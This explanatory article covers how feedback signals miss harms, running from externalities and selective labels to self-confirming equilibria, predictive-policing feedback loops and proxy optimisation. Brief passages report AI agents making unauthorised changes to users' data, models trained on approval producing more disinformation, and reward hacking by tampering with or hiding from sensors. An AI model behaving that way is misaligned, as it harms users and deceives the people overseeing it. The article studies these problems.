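# How learning systems miss the harm they cause, and how monitoring can detect it

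## What does it mean for a feedback signal to miss a harm?

A learning system is a program whose behaviour changes in response to measurements of its results. Recommender systems respond to clicks, credit models to repayments, and chatbots to ratings from users and paid reviewers. These measurements are the system's feedback signal, and they cover only part of what it does. A missed harm is one that the system causes but that does not appear in its feedback signal. The learning process does not correct for such a harm, so the harm can grow while every measurement improves. Economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have all studied the problem, mostly under different names.

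### The feedback loop

Learning from feedback is a loop. The system takes an action, such as answering a question. The action has effects. For example, the user learns something or forms a false belief, and may pass it on to a friend. A sensor picks up some of those effects. In a chat product, the sensor may be just a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The sensor's readings form the signal, which is usually a number. An update then changes the system so that actions that raised the signal become more likely, and the changed system takes the next action.

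Control engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses control engineering terms to describe automated decisions about loans, jobs and college places. A lender's computer records features x, such as a credit score, and later an outcome y, such as whether the borrower repaid. Both are imperfect stand-ins for the person. The model uses x to make a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision d, such as lending if the predicted chance of repayment passes a threshold. The pair (x, y) can then join the data used to retrain the model. If the borrower repays the loan but it wrecks their marriage, neither x nor y changes, so retraining cannot take that harm into account.

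People want a learning system to raise true utility, meaning how good an outcome is when everything they care about counts. In practice, the system raises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for true utility. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a platform that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. So the designers build their proxy from revenue and quality. Diversity and well-being become unmentioned attributes, which are things people care about that the proxy leaves out. As the platform optimises the proxy, true utility rises for a while and then falls. The paper proves conditions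 under which such a fall is certain.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, so the rating is the proxy. A monitor is a measurement that people use to check a system but not to train it. A follow-up survey is a monitor as long as nobody trains the system on its answers.

### Two versions of a chatbot

Suppose a company tries two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 chats each. Some chats do harm that nobody rates down. The user may have followed bad advice about a medicine, for instance, and thanked the chatbot for it. Count each good rating as +1 and each harm as −10:

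| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Good ratings | 800 | 850 |
| Harms that nobody rates down | 20 | 60 |
| True utility | 800 − 200 = 600 | 850 − 600 = 250 |

B gets higher ratings, so the company releases it. The approval rate rises from 80% to 85%, but true utility falls by more than half, and the next candidate only has to beat B.

The weight of −10 is arbitrary, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Version B has 50 more good ratings and 40 more harms, so A is better whenever one harm outweighs 50/40 = 1.25 good ratings. If all the harmed chats had earned good ratings, and the users had instead noticed the harm and withheld them, A would drop to 780 and B to 790, so B would still win. A wins only if those users also press thumbs-down and the company subtracts bad ratings from good ones, which gives 760 for A and 730 for B. Even then, A leads by only 30, because every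 bad rating counts the same no matter how severe the harm was.

Companies choose between model versions partly on user approval, as OpenAI did before releasing the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reproduced this pattern under controlled conditions. Two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model played twenty readers with different personas, who picked the message they preferred, and training reinforced the majority's choice. A separate check compared each message with the product description, biography or news article it was based on. When the models were also trained to predict the readers' comments, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's, and the share of its posts containing disinformation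 rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

Those rates are low, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell after training, from 7.8% to 5.5%. But harmful content rose in nine out of ten comparisons. El and Zou tested human readers on only one task, and the readers did not correct for the increase. Shown pairs of product descriptions, they chose the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, although training had made misrepresentation slightly more common in its pitches.

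### Five ways a harm goes missing

A harm can leave the signal unchanged, or even raise it, for five common reasons, and several can apply to the same harm.

Often nothing measures the harm. An office assistant asked to cancel one meeting may cancel the whole recurring series, and a test that checks only whether that meeting was cancelled will still pass. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for such extra changes in 2,211 runs by eleven language models on email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change that the user had not authorised. That figure is on the high side because it includes ambiguous requests, which had no goal to fail and where any change before a clarifying question counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks the share was 4.1%, and an unauthorised change is not always harmful. These caveats are less likely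 to account for the differences between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, so task success barely distinguishes them, but they made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5%.

Other harms fall on people outside the feedback loop. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles and splashes nearby pedestrians. This minimizes travel time, and the passenger who rates the trip arrives sooner without being splashed. People can also leave the loop. Pagan and colleagues point to voice assistants that understand non-native speakers less well. Some of those speakers stop using the product, so the company then collects speech mainly from people it already serves well, and the model gets worse for everyone who left.

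A feedback signal can also miss a harm because it is collected too early. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. The group with GPT-5 did better while they had it, but afterwards solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. (A first run found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rules may have kept more weak solvers in the AI group.) Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, found the same reversal among nearly a thousand high-school students. Access to a plain GPT-4 chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but once it was removed, those students scored 17% lower than students who had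 never had it. A second tutor, with prompts designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. Someone comparing only practice grades would have correctly preferred the second tutor to the first, but would also have preferred the harmful one to no tutor at all. Even in Liu's experiment, where the delay was only minutes, a rating collected at the end of the assisted problems would have come too early to detect the harm.

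Other systems record outcomes only for some of their actions. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan; in the notation above, (x, y) enters the data only when d is a yes. When a refusal keeps a reliable borrower from buying a house, nothing in the data shows that it was a mistake. Bail has the same structure. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, detaining people before trial hides the outcomes that a risk score predicts, such as whether they would have missed their court date or committed another crime. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. The data therefore show when someone is released and goes on to offend, but not when someone is detained who would not have offended.

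Finally, a sensor can record the harm and the system can count it as success. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report a bug that made Microsoft's search engine Bing show very poor results to some users. Queries per user went up by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked better beside bad results, so people clicked on more of them. Kohavi and colleagues trace the mistake by splitting the total:

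monthly queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of an experiment fixes the number of users, and more queries per session can mean that people are struggling. The recommendation is to raise sessions per user, since satisfied users come back.

The Bing bug is worse than the other cases in one respect, because the harm raises the signal. The update therefore reinforces the harm, whereas it would merely fail to discourage a harm that didn't affect the signal. Measuring queries more precisely would only strengthen this reinforcement.

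### Externalities and side effects

Economists studied harm to outsiders long before learning systems existed, and they call a cost or benefit to people not directly involved in a transaction an externality. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, explains that externalities cause problems when they are large and prices do not reflect them. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick discussed harmful external effects in the nineteenth century, but according to Medema (2020) both hesitated to recommend state intervention. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou later firmly established the idea in economics. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou distinguished the private net product of an activity, which goes to the owner, from its social net product, which counts the effects on everyone. He observed that industrialists are generally interested only in the private net product. By the time Coase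 published *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the standard example was a factory whose smoke harms the neighbours.

The factory's feedback signal is profit, which its smoke does not lower. The owner can still see the smoke and choose to ignore it, but a learning system without a smoke sensor has no information about it. Pigou's followers would tax the smoke so that its cost appears in the owner's accounts. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) proposes a similar change for algorithms, which is to include harm to outsiders in the quantity being optimised. In one of its examples, a company staggers access to the water cooler to cut waiting time, and employees lose the conversations they used to have there. They count as outsiders, even though they work for the company, because the calculation left out what they wanted. Both remedies require somebody to notice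 the harm and put a number on it first, which is most of the difficulty when the feedback signal misses it.

AI researchers usually call harms that the feedback signal misses "negative side effects", a term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper's example is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but the room may contain too many other breakable things to list. An objective that covers only one aspect of the surroundings gives no weight to the rest, so the robot might do great damage for a tiny gain in speed. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because they tend to disturb surroundings that people have already arranged to suit themselves. They also made the link to economics, describing the aim as avoiding negative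 externalities, since a side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented.

### Omission and falsification

A signal can omit a harm and still be accurate. In the chatbot example, users really did give version B all 850 of its good ratings. If they had given 700 and the program had altered the counter to show 850, the problem would be tampering. Amodei and colleagues discuss tampering separately, as an extreme form of "reward hacking" called wireheading. Their example is a game-playing program that interferes with the sensor that counts its score.

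A feedback signal can miss a harm because the system has changed what its sensor can detect. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might cover the mess with something opaque. Its camera would accurately record what is in view, but the room would still be dirty.

The kind of check that will help depends on this difference. Recounting the original ratings can reveal an altered counter. But recounting version B's ratings will give 850 every time, so finding the 60 harms requires measuring something other than ratings.

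## Why can a system's beliefs look confirmed while it does harm?

A learning system acts on beliefs, such as how likely a borrower is to repay, and its actions partly determine what evidence it sees next. A false belief can therefore produce evidence that supports it. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can predict which customers will tip generously, and who gives those customers better service. If better service brings better tips, his predictions come true even if he has no skill at predicting.

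### The waiter's tips

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose good service raises the chance of a good tip from 40% to 70% for every customer, and the waiter's predictions are worthless. He serves 100 customers and expects half of them to tip well.

| Chance of a good tip | Customers he expects to tip well | Customers he expects to tip badly |
|---|---|---|
| His usual practice | 70% (good service) | 40% (poor service) |
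| A coin toss decides who gets good service | 55% | 55% |

Under his usual practice, about 35 of the 50 favoured customers tip well and 30 of the other 50 do not, so 65 of his 100 predictions come true. With the coin toss, only half would. His record could look good even if his favourites were the stingier group. Suppose they tip well 30% of the time after poor service and 60% after good service, while everyone else tips well 50% and 80% of the time. Since he gives only his favourites good service, he would see 60% of them tip well and 50% of the others, and conclude that he was right.

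Meanwhile, half the customers get poor service for no good reason. The waiter loses too, because in the first example he would get 70 good tips instead of 55 if he served everybody well. He never sees the 15 tips he missed, and neither the poor service nor the lost tips make his predictions look wrong.

Einhorn and Hogarth point out that the waiter could test his predictions by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. If his predictions are worthless, this costs him nothing, because he still serves 50 people well and collects about 55 good tips. But if he can spot generous customers, he may lose income by neglecting them. He cannot know in advance which is the case, so he may choose not to run the experiment even if he understands the problem.

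### Learning from selected outcomes

The waiter at least sees a tip from every customer, but an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and a lender never sees whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of such cases in 1978. In the model, a person judges each option, acts on the judgement, and then uses the results to assess how good the judgement was. The results depend partly on the quality of the judgement, but also on the base rate (the share of options that would turn out well anyway), the selection ratio (the share the person picks) and any effect of selection itself. Under a wide range of these conditions, people could become overconfident in poor judgement and stay that way.

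For example, suppose that 60% of applicants could do a job untrained, and 80% could do it after training. An employer who hires and trains 20 out of 100 applicants after a worthless interview can expect 16 to succeed, and may credit the interview. About 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have succeeded with the same training, which is evidence against the interview. But the employer's records don't show that these 64 people missed out on a job they could have done.

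People's habits of mind make this harder. According to Einhorn and Hogarth, people tend to remember how many times something happened rather than how often it happened out of the times it could have, and they seldom look for evidence against their own views. Einhorn calls tasks like these "outcome-irrelevant learning structures". If someone misunderstands how the task works, good outcomes may not correct their judgement and may even make it harder to correct. Software can store every failure it records, but it has no more data on the 80 rejected applicants than the employer.

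### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists have a precise definition of this kind of stable mistake. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced it in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine did so independently in 1993. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, extends it to people who doubt their own models. The original theory concerns players who are uncertain about one another's behaviour, but it also works for one agent facing an uncertain world. Write

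- s for the state of the world, which follows some true probability distribution p,
- μ for the agent's belief, which is also a probability distribution over s,
- u(a, s) for how good the result is when the agent takes action a,
- f(a, s) for the feedback that the agent then receives.

An action a* and a belief μ form a self-confirming equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

1. **Optimality:** no other action has a higher expected u under μ.
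2. **Confirmation:** the feedback f(a*, s) has the same distribution under μ as under p.

The confirmation condition applies only to the action that the agent takes. It allows the agent's belief μ to be wrong about anything that would show up only under a different action, or that never shows up at all. Formenti finds this idea in Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1937 that people's plans may be in equilibrium only because people have no chance to learn facts that would change those plans.

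We can split the state into two parts, s = (r, h), where r is the user's rating and h is the harm the user suffers. If the feedback consists only of r, the confirmation condition requires μ to be right about ratings but allows any belief about harm.

In the earlier example, version B of the chatbot gets 850 good ratings and does 60 harms in 1,000 chats. Those ratings are consistent with the belief that B never harms anyone, but also with the belief that it does 60 harms, or 600. The optimality condition, however, depends on the harm. Version B earns 50 more good ratings than version A, and each harm counts as −10, so the company prefers B whenever it believes that B does fewer than five extra harms per 1,000 chats. The true difference is 40. A company that believes the difference is zero is in a self-confirming equilibrium, and more ratings would give it no reason to switch to version A.

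Formenti cites a standard result that such mistakes are impossible when agents observe their own payoffs and what they learn about the world does not depend on which action they take. Such agents have accurate information about the payoff of every available action, so they choose as they would if they knew the truth. The waiter observes his payoff, but he learns only how a customer tips for the service he gave. The chatbot company does not observe its payoff, if that payoff is true utility, because ratings leave out the harms.

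When an agent observes its payoffs, any belief that fits the feedback gives the right value for its current action, so the agent can be wrong only about the alternatives. Many economic models assume that people observe their payoffs, which is reasonable for a waiter counting tips. The assumption fails when the agent misses a harm, and the agent can then be badly wrong about the value of its current action. A person who rates an AI system's work without seeing all of it can be wrong in the same way.

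Formenti also proves that poorer feedback never removes a self-confirming outcome. If a belief fits the ratings and medical records an agent sees, it also fits the ratings alone. Extra measurements can remove such outcomes, but only by distinguishing states of the world that looked the same before. Replacing the thumbs-up button with a five-star scale would not help if the harm doesn't change the number of stars.

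Caution does not reliably help either. As Formenti recounts, Battigalli and colleagues proved in 2015 that when agents observe their payoffs, a stronger dislike of ambiguity (not knowing which probabilities are right) preserves every existing self-confirming outcome and may add more. The waiter knows what his usual service earns but not what he would earn by serving people differently, and the more he dislikes that uncertainty, the better his habit looks. Formenti's agents also worry that all the models they have thought of may be wrong. A counterexample in the thesis shows that more aversion to uncertainty can then remove a self-confirming outcome.

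### When the best available model is wrong

A belief can also survive although the feedback contradicts it. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study agents who consider only a limited set of models, none of which may be true. Each model θ gives a probability Q_θ(y | a) to every consequence y of an action a, and the true probability is Q(y | a). When the agent keeps taking action a*, its belief settles on whichever models minimise

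K(θ) = Σ_y Q(y | a*) × log [ Q(y | a*) / Q_θ(y | a*) ]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit the truth and is zero only when they match exactly. A self-confirming equilibrium requires a divergence of zero. A Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that the divergence be as small as the agent's set of models allows, and that the agent's action be the best one given the resulting belief. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their behaviour stabilises, it does so at a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

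In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, then praises or criticises, then watches the student perform again. The two scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so nothing the instructor says makes any difference. The instructor, however, assumes that

second score = first score + effect of the praise or criticism + noise

Suppose the instructor praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one. The criticised students' first scores average about −0.8 and their second scores average 0, so scores rise by about 0.8 after criticism. They fall by the same amount after praise. Both changes are regression to the mean, but in the best-fitting version of the instructor's model, criticism causes the gain and praise causes the loss. The instructor now has a reason to criticise some good performances as well.

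The feedback contains evidence of the mistake. After criticism, the model predicts a second score of −1.2 for a student who first scored −2, and +0.7 for a student who first scored −0.1. Students with either first score will actually average 0 the second time. The errors cancel out across all the criticised students, so the mistake doesn't show up in the average error, but a plot of the errors against first scores would show a clear slope.

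A company can use the same check to discover that its model is wrong about something the company measures. The check cannot reveal the chatbot's missed harms, because the belief that version B is harmless can predict the ratings perfectly and leave no errors to plot. Low prediction error is therefore good evidence about ratings but no evidence about harms that don't affect them. Formenti makes the same distinction. If even the best-fitting model mispredicts the feedback, the feedback falsifies that model, which therefore cannot support a self-confirming equilibrium.

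Esponda and Pouzo note that an agent with a wrong model may hold false beliefs even if it keeps experimenting. If the instructor tossed a coin to choose between praise and criticism, the estimated effects of both would correctly fall to zero, but the instructor would still wrongly expect a student who scored −2 to score −2 again.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. PredPol, the best-known product, borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in its area, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites a critic who argues that the method suits earthquakes better because seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens, while officers on patrol can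 discover crimes only in the area they are patrolling.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the process to an urn of coloured balls. A city has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each day goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
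2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A, or λ_B in area B.
3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour.

The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. When the shares don't match, one area gets too many patrols and the other gets too little protection. Residents of the over-patrolled area face arrest for things that go unrecorded elsewhere.

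If the two areas have equal crime rates, the right split is 50:50. The share of red balls settles in the long run, but at a value that depends on luck and the starting counts. That value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the initial numbers of red and black balls. Starting with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. Starting with six red and four black, the final red share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The crime rate affects only how fast the urn settles. A disparity in the old records therefore tends to persist, although sending the officer out by coin toss would eventually show that the areas are the same.

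Now let the officer find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B has 11/21, or 52.4%, of the crime. If x is the current share of black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

At x = 50%, this gives 52.4%, which is the right answer. But at x = 52.4%, it gives 54.8%, because the extra patrols in B multiply its slightly higher crime rate. The result exceeds x for every x between 0 and 100%, so the share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit every patrol goes to B.

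With rates this close, the urn approaches that limit very slowly. On the average path from ten balls of each colour, B's share reaches 60% after about 1,400 recorded crimes, but 90% only after about 350 billion. Over any realistic period, the starting counts and early luck affect B's share far more than the difference between 10% and 11%.

Real records can start out much further apart. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations using police records and drug-use estimates for Oakland, California, assembled by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The area with the most records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. The two areas' estimated rates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. The right policy would have sent 61% of patrols to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending all of them there. Each ball also had a 1% chance of being removed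 every round, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Removing balls keeps the urn small, so each new record shifts the shares more.

While both areas still get patrols, the fault resembles the instructor's. The urn uses crime records as a measure of crime without adjusting for the number of patrols that produced them. In the example with 10% and 11%, an analyst who divided the crimes found in each area by the days patrolled there would recover those two rates and see that the split of patrols was wrong. Once patrols stop going to A, the analyst gets no new data from there, and any belief about crime in A fits the feedback.

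### Correcting the urn

Ensign and colleagues propose a small change to the third step. When the officer finds a crime, the system draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball differs in colour from the first. The chance of adding a red ball is then x(1 − x)λ_A, where x now stands for the share of red balls, and the chance of adding a black one is x(1 − x)λ_B. Both chances include the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates.

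Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in either place. The uncorrected records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which leaves nine records from each place.

It also throws away 82 records out of 100. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, an alternative from survey statistics, keeps every record and weights it by the inverse of the chance of collecting it. Each of B's ten records would then count nine times as much as one of A's, but the estimate for B would still be based on ten crimes. Neither method works for an area that has no chance of getting a patrol.

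The correction only filters the input records, so it needs no access to the software's internal workings. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not converge on the true shares. The filtered predictions still fluctuated, but around the true shares.

### What residents' reports change

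Police also learn about crimes when residents call them. These reports come from both areas every day, wherever the officer is, so they keep adding balls for the area with fewer patrols. Let w_r be the weight of reports in the records and w_d the weight of crimes that patrols discover, with w_r + w_d = 1, and suppose that both reflect the true crime rates. In the long run B's share of patrols, x, has to equal its share of new records:

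x = λ_B(w_r + w_d·x) / [ λ_B(w_r + w_d·x) + λ_A(w_r + w_d(1 − x)) ]

Solving this with equal weights gives the last column below.

| Share of patrols going to the higher-crime area | Correct share | Patrol discoveries only | Discoveries and reports, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland's two most-recorded areas | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
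| Oakland's most-recorded area and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Reports remove most of the error. If the two areas have equal crime rates, reports remove all of it, because x = 50% is then the only solution. Otherwise, some error remains as long as discoveries carry any weight, since the area with more patrols still contributes more discoveries. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the error peaks at about 7 percentage points, where one area has roughly three times as much crime as the other. The error shrinks for wider gaps because nearly all patrols should then go to one area anyway. When the data include both reports and discoveries, the correction filters only the discoveries and gives reports from the unpatrolled area full weight.

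Equal weights probably overstate the problem for most crimes. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6%. If discoveries had a weight of 6% and everything else 94%, the last row of the table would show 61.3%, which is almost correct, instead of 65.9%. Drug offences are different, because they rarely have a victim who calls the police. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, tried to limit the problem by using offences whose reporting depends less on whether police are present.

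### Simplifications and later findings

The urn model has one officer, two areas and no information beyond a count of crimes. In it, patrols do not deter crime, and different types of crime do not interact. The most generous assumption is that reported and discovered crimes both track the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and warn that their correction might not work if the assumption fails.

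Crime reporting differs between groups. The 2024 paper on under-reporting describes research in Kensington, where middle-class complaints were more likely to reach the police and enter the records. Police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but residents report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other. Software trained on reports alone will send two thirds of its patrols to the first area. Later reports will keep matching the software's predictions, even if the patrols have no effect on the data.

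*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that Akpinar and colleagues found this effect in a simulation of Bogotá. Two different prediction models placed fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests looking for such districts by comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile can show an auditor where to look but, according to the paper, does not measure the missing crime.

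Other simulations support the basic mechanism of the urn. Semsar and colleagues describe one by Chapman and colleagues, who ran PredPol on synthetic crimes scattered at random. Clear hot spots formed within 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback from patrols. Chapman and colleagues blamed the assumptions built into the prediction model. Semsar and colleagues object that sending police to only ten regions could have produced hot spots under any model, and that the run without feedback is evidence against Chapman and colleagues' explanation.

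Their own simulation covered 300 days in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Hot-spot policing had similar feedback problems. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the simulated period, but its bias grew faster, so it could do worse over a longer one. In some cases the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. A feedback loop amplifies whatever pattern is already in the records, and that pattern differs from city to city.

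There is less evidence from real deployments. Semsar and colleagues discuss a randomised trial in Los Angeles, in which an algorithm chose the hot spots on some days and human analysts chose them on others. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. They did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use, which is when the urn model predicts the most trouble. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, not with the true distribution of crime, and both could have neglected the same areas.

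## When does leaving a cost out of the objective make things worse overall?

The patrol software in the last section relied on inaccurate estimates of where crime happens. A system with accurate estimates can also do harm if its objective leaves out something people care about. Every practical objective leaves something out, but many are still useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model to find out when an omission leaves people worse off. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the model but argues that it supports a different answer.

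### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number measures one attribute that people care about, and higher is better. The model has four other parts:

- True utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so anything good uses up some of a limited supply of money, time or attention.
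- Each attribute has a lower bound, which is the worst value it can take.
- The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.

The system changes the state gradually, always within the constraint, and pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. If an unmentioned attribute, such as community well-being, is still above its minimum, the system can lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which does not include well-being. This frees some of the limited resource, which the system can use to increase an attribute in the proxy and so raise the proxy's value. The system therefore has not reached the highest possible proxy value, and it cannot settle until well-being is at its minimum.

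The proof doesn't use true utility, so the result doesn't depend on how much people value well-being. It does assume that every attribute competes for the same resource. If maintaining well-being used none of that resource, lowering it would free none for other attributes, and the system would have no reason to do so. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the result depends heavily on assumptions of this kind. Real attributes can also support each other, as when contented users come back and click on more advertisements, and optimising the proxy then protects some of the attributes it omits.

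### A worked example

On the platform from the first section, true utility is the sum of revenue, quality, diversity and well-being, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Let no attribute fall below zero. (Below zero, lowering an attribute would make its square larger, so it would use up resources instead of freeing them.)

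Suppose the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, then raises revenue and quality together:

| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Because the attributes are squared, the more there is of one, the more of the others must be given up to increase it further. At the start, a small rise in the proxy reduces diversity and well-being by only a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the loss equals the gain, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) it is seven times the gain. Over the last row of the table, the proxy rises by 0.14 and true utility falls by 1.86.

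Whether the platform ends up worse off depends on where it starts and how much the proxy leaves out. From (1, 1, 5, 5), which leaves some of the resource unused, true utility rises from 12 to 14.14. From the original starting point, where true utility is 16, a proxy with three of the four attributes would raise it to 17.32, and a proxy with only one would lower it to 10. From (5, 5, 5, 5), every incomplete proxy lowers true utility.

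### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. The condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have a true utility of at least u is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. Compact means that the set includes its own edge and does not go on forever in any direction. Loosely, anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

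The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every attribute the proxy leaves out and every utility level u, optimising the proxy brings true utility down to u or below when that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

A smaller example from Neth shows this with two attributes, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimising the proxy gives y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25. If the lower bound on y is −10 instead, the system cuts y to −10, which frees only enough of the resource to raise x to 4.32. The proxy gains 0.07, while true utility falls from 4.25 to −5.68. With a lower bound of −1,000, true utility would fall to about −996.

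In another of Neth's examples, the condition fails and the omission does no harm. True utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Gaining a unit of y means giving up a unit of x, but y is worth twice as much per unit, no matter how much x has already been given up. Optimising the proxy still drives x to its minimum, but this also maximises true utility.

The difference lies in what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the amount of true utility that a little more of the resource would buy if the system spent it on that attribute:

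sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

On the platform this equals 1/(2sᵢ), so an attribute becomes less sensitive as it grows. Diminishing returns and rising costs both have this effect. Under some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In the harmless example the sensitivities are always 1 and 2, so the trade never stops being worthwhile.

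### Neth's criticism

Neth objects that the theorem depends on low bounds, which may not exist. In the earlier example with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the proxy is x and neither attribute can fall below zero. Optimizing x lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the system starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the system starts at (2, 2). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why utility falls in one and rises in the other.

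The condition also excludes any true utility with a floor. If utility can never fall below 0, every state that satisfies the constraint has a utility of at least 0, and the set of these states is unbounded. But optimising the proxy can still reduce a utility that has a floor. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps utility between 0 and 1 without changing how states rank, and optimising the proxy from (3, 3) still makes things worse.

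Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound, and the starting state is better than every possible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound.

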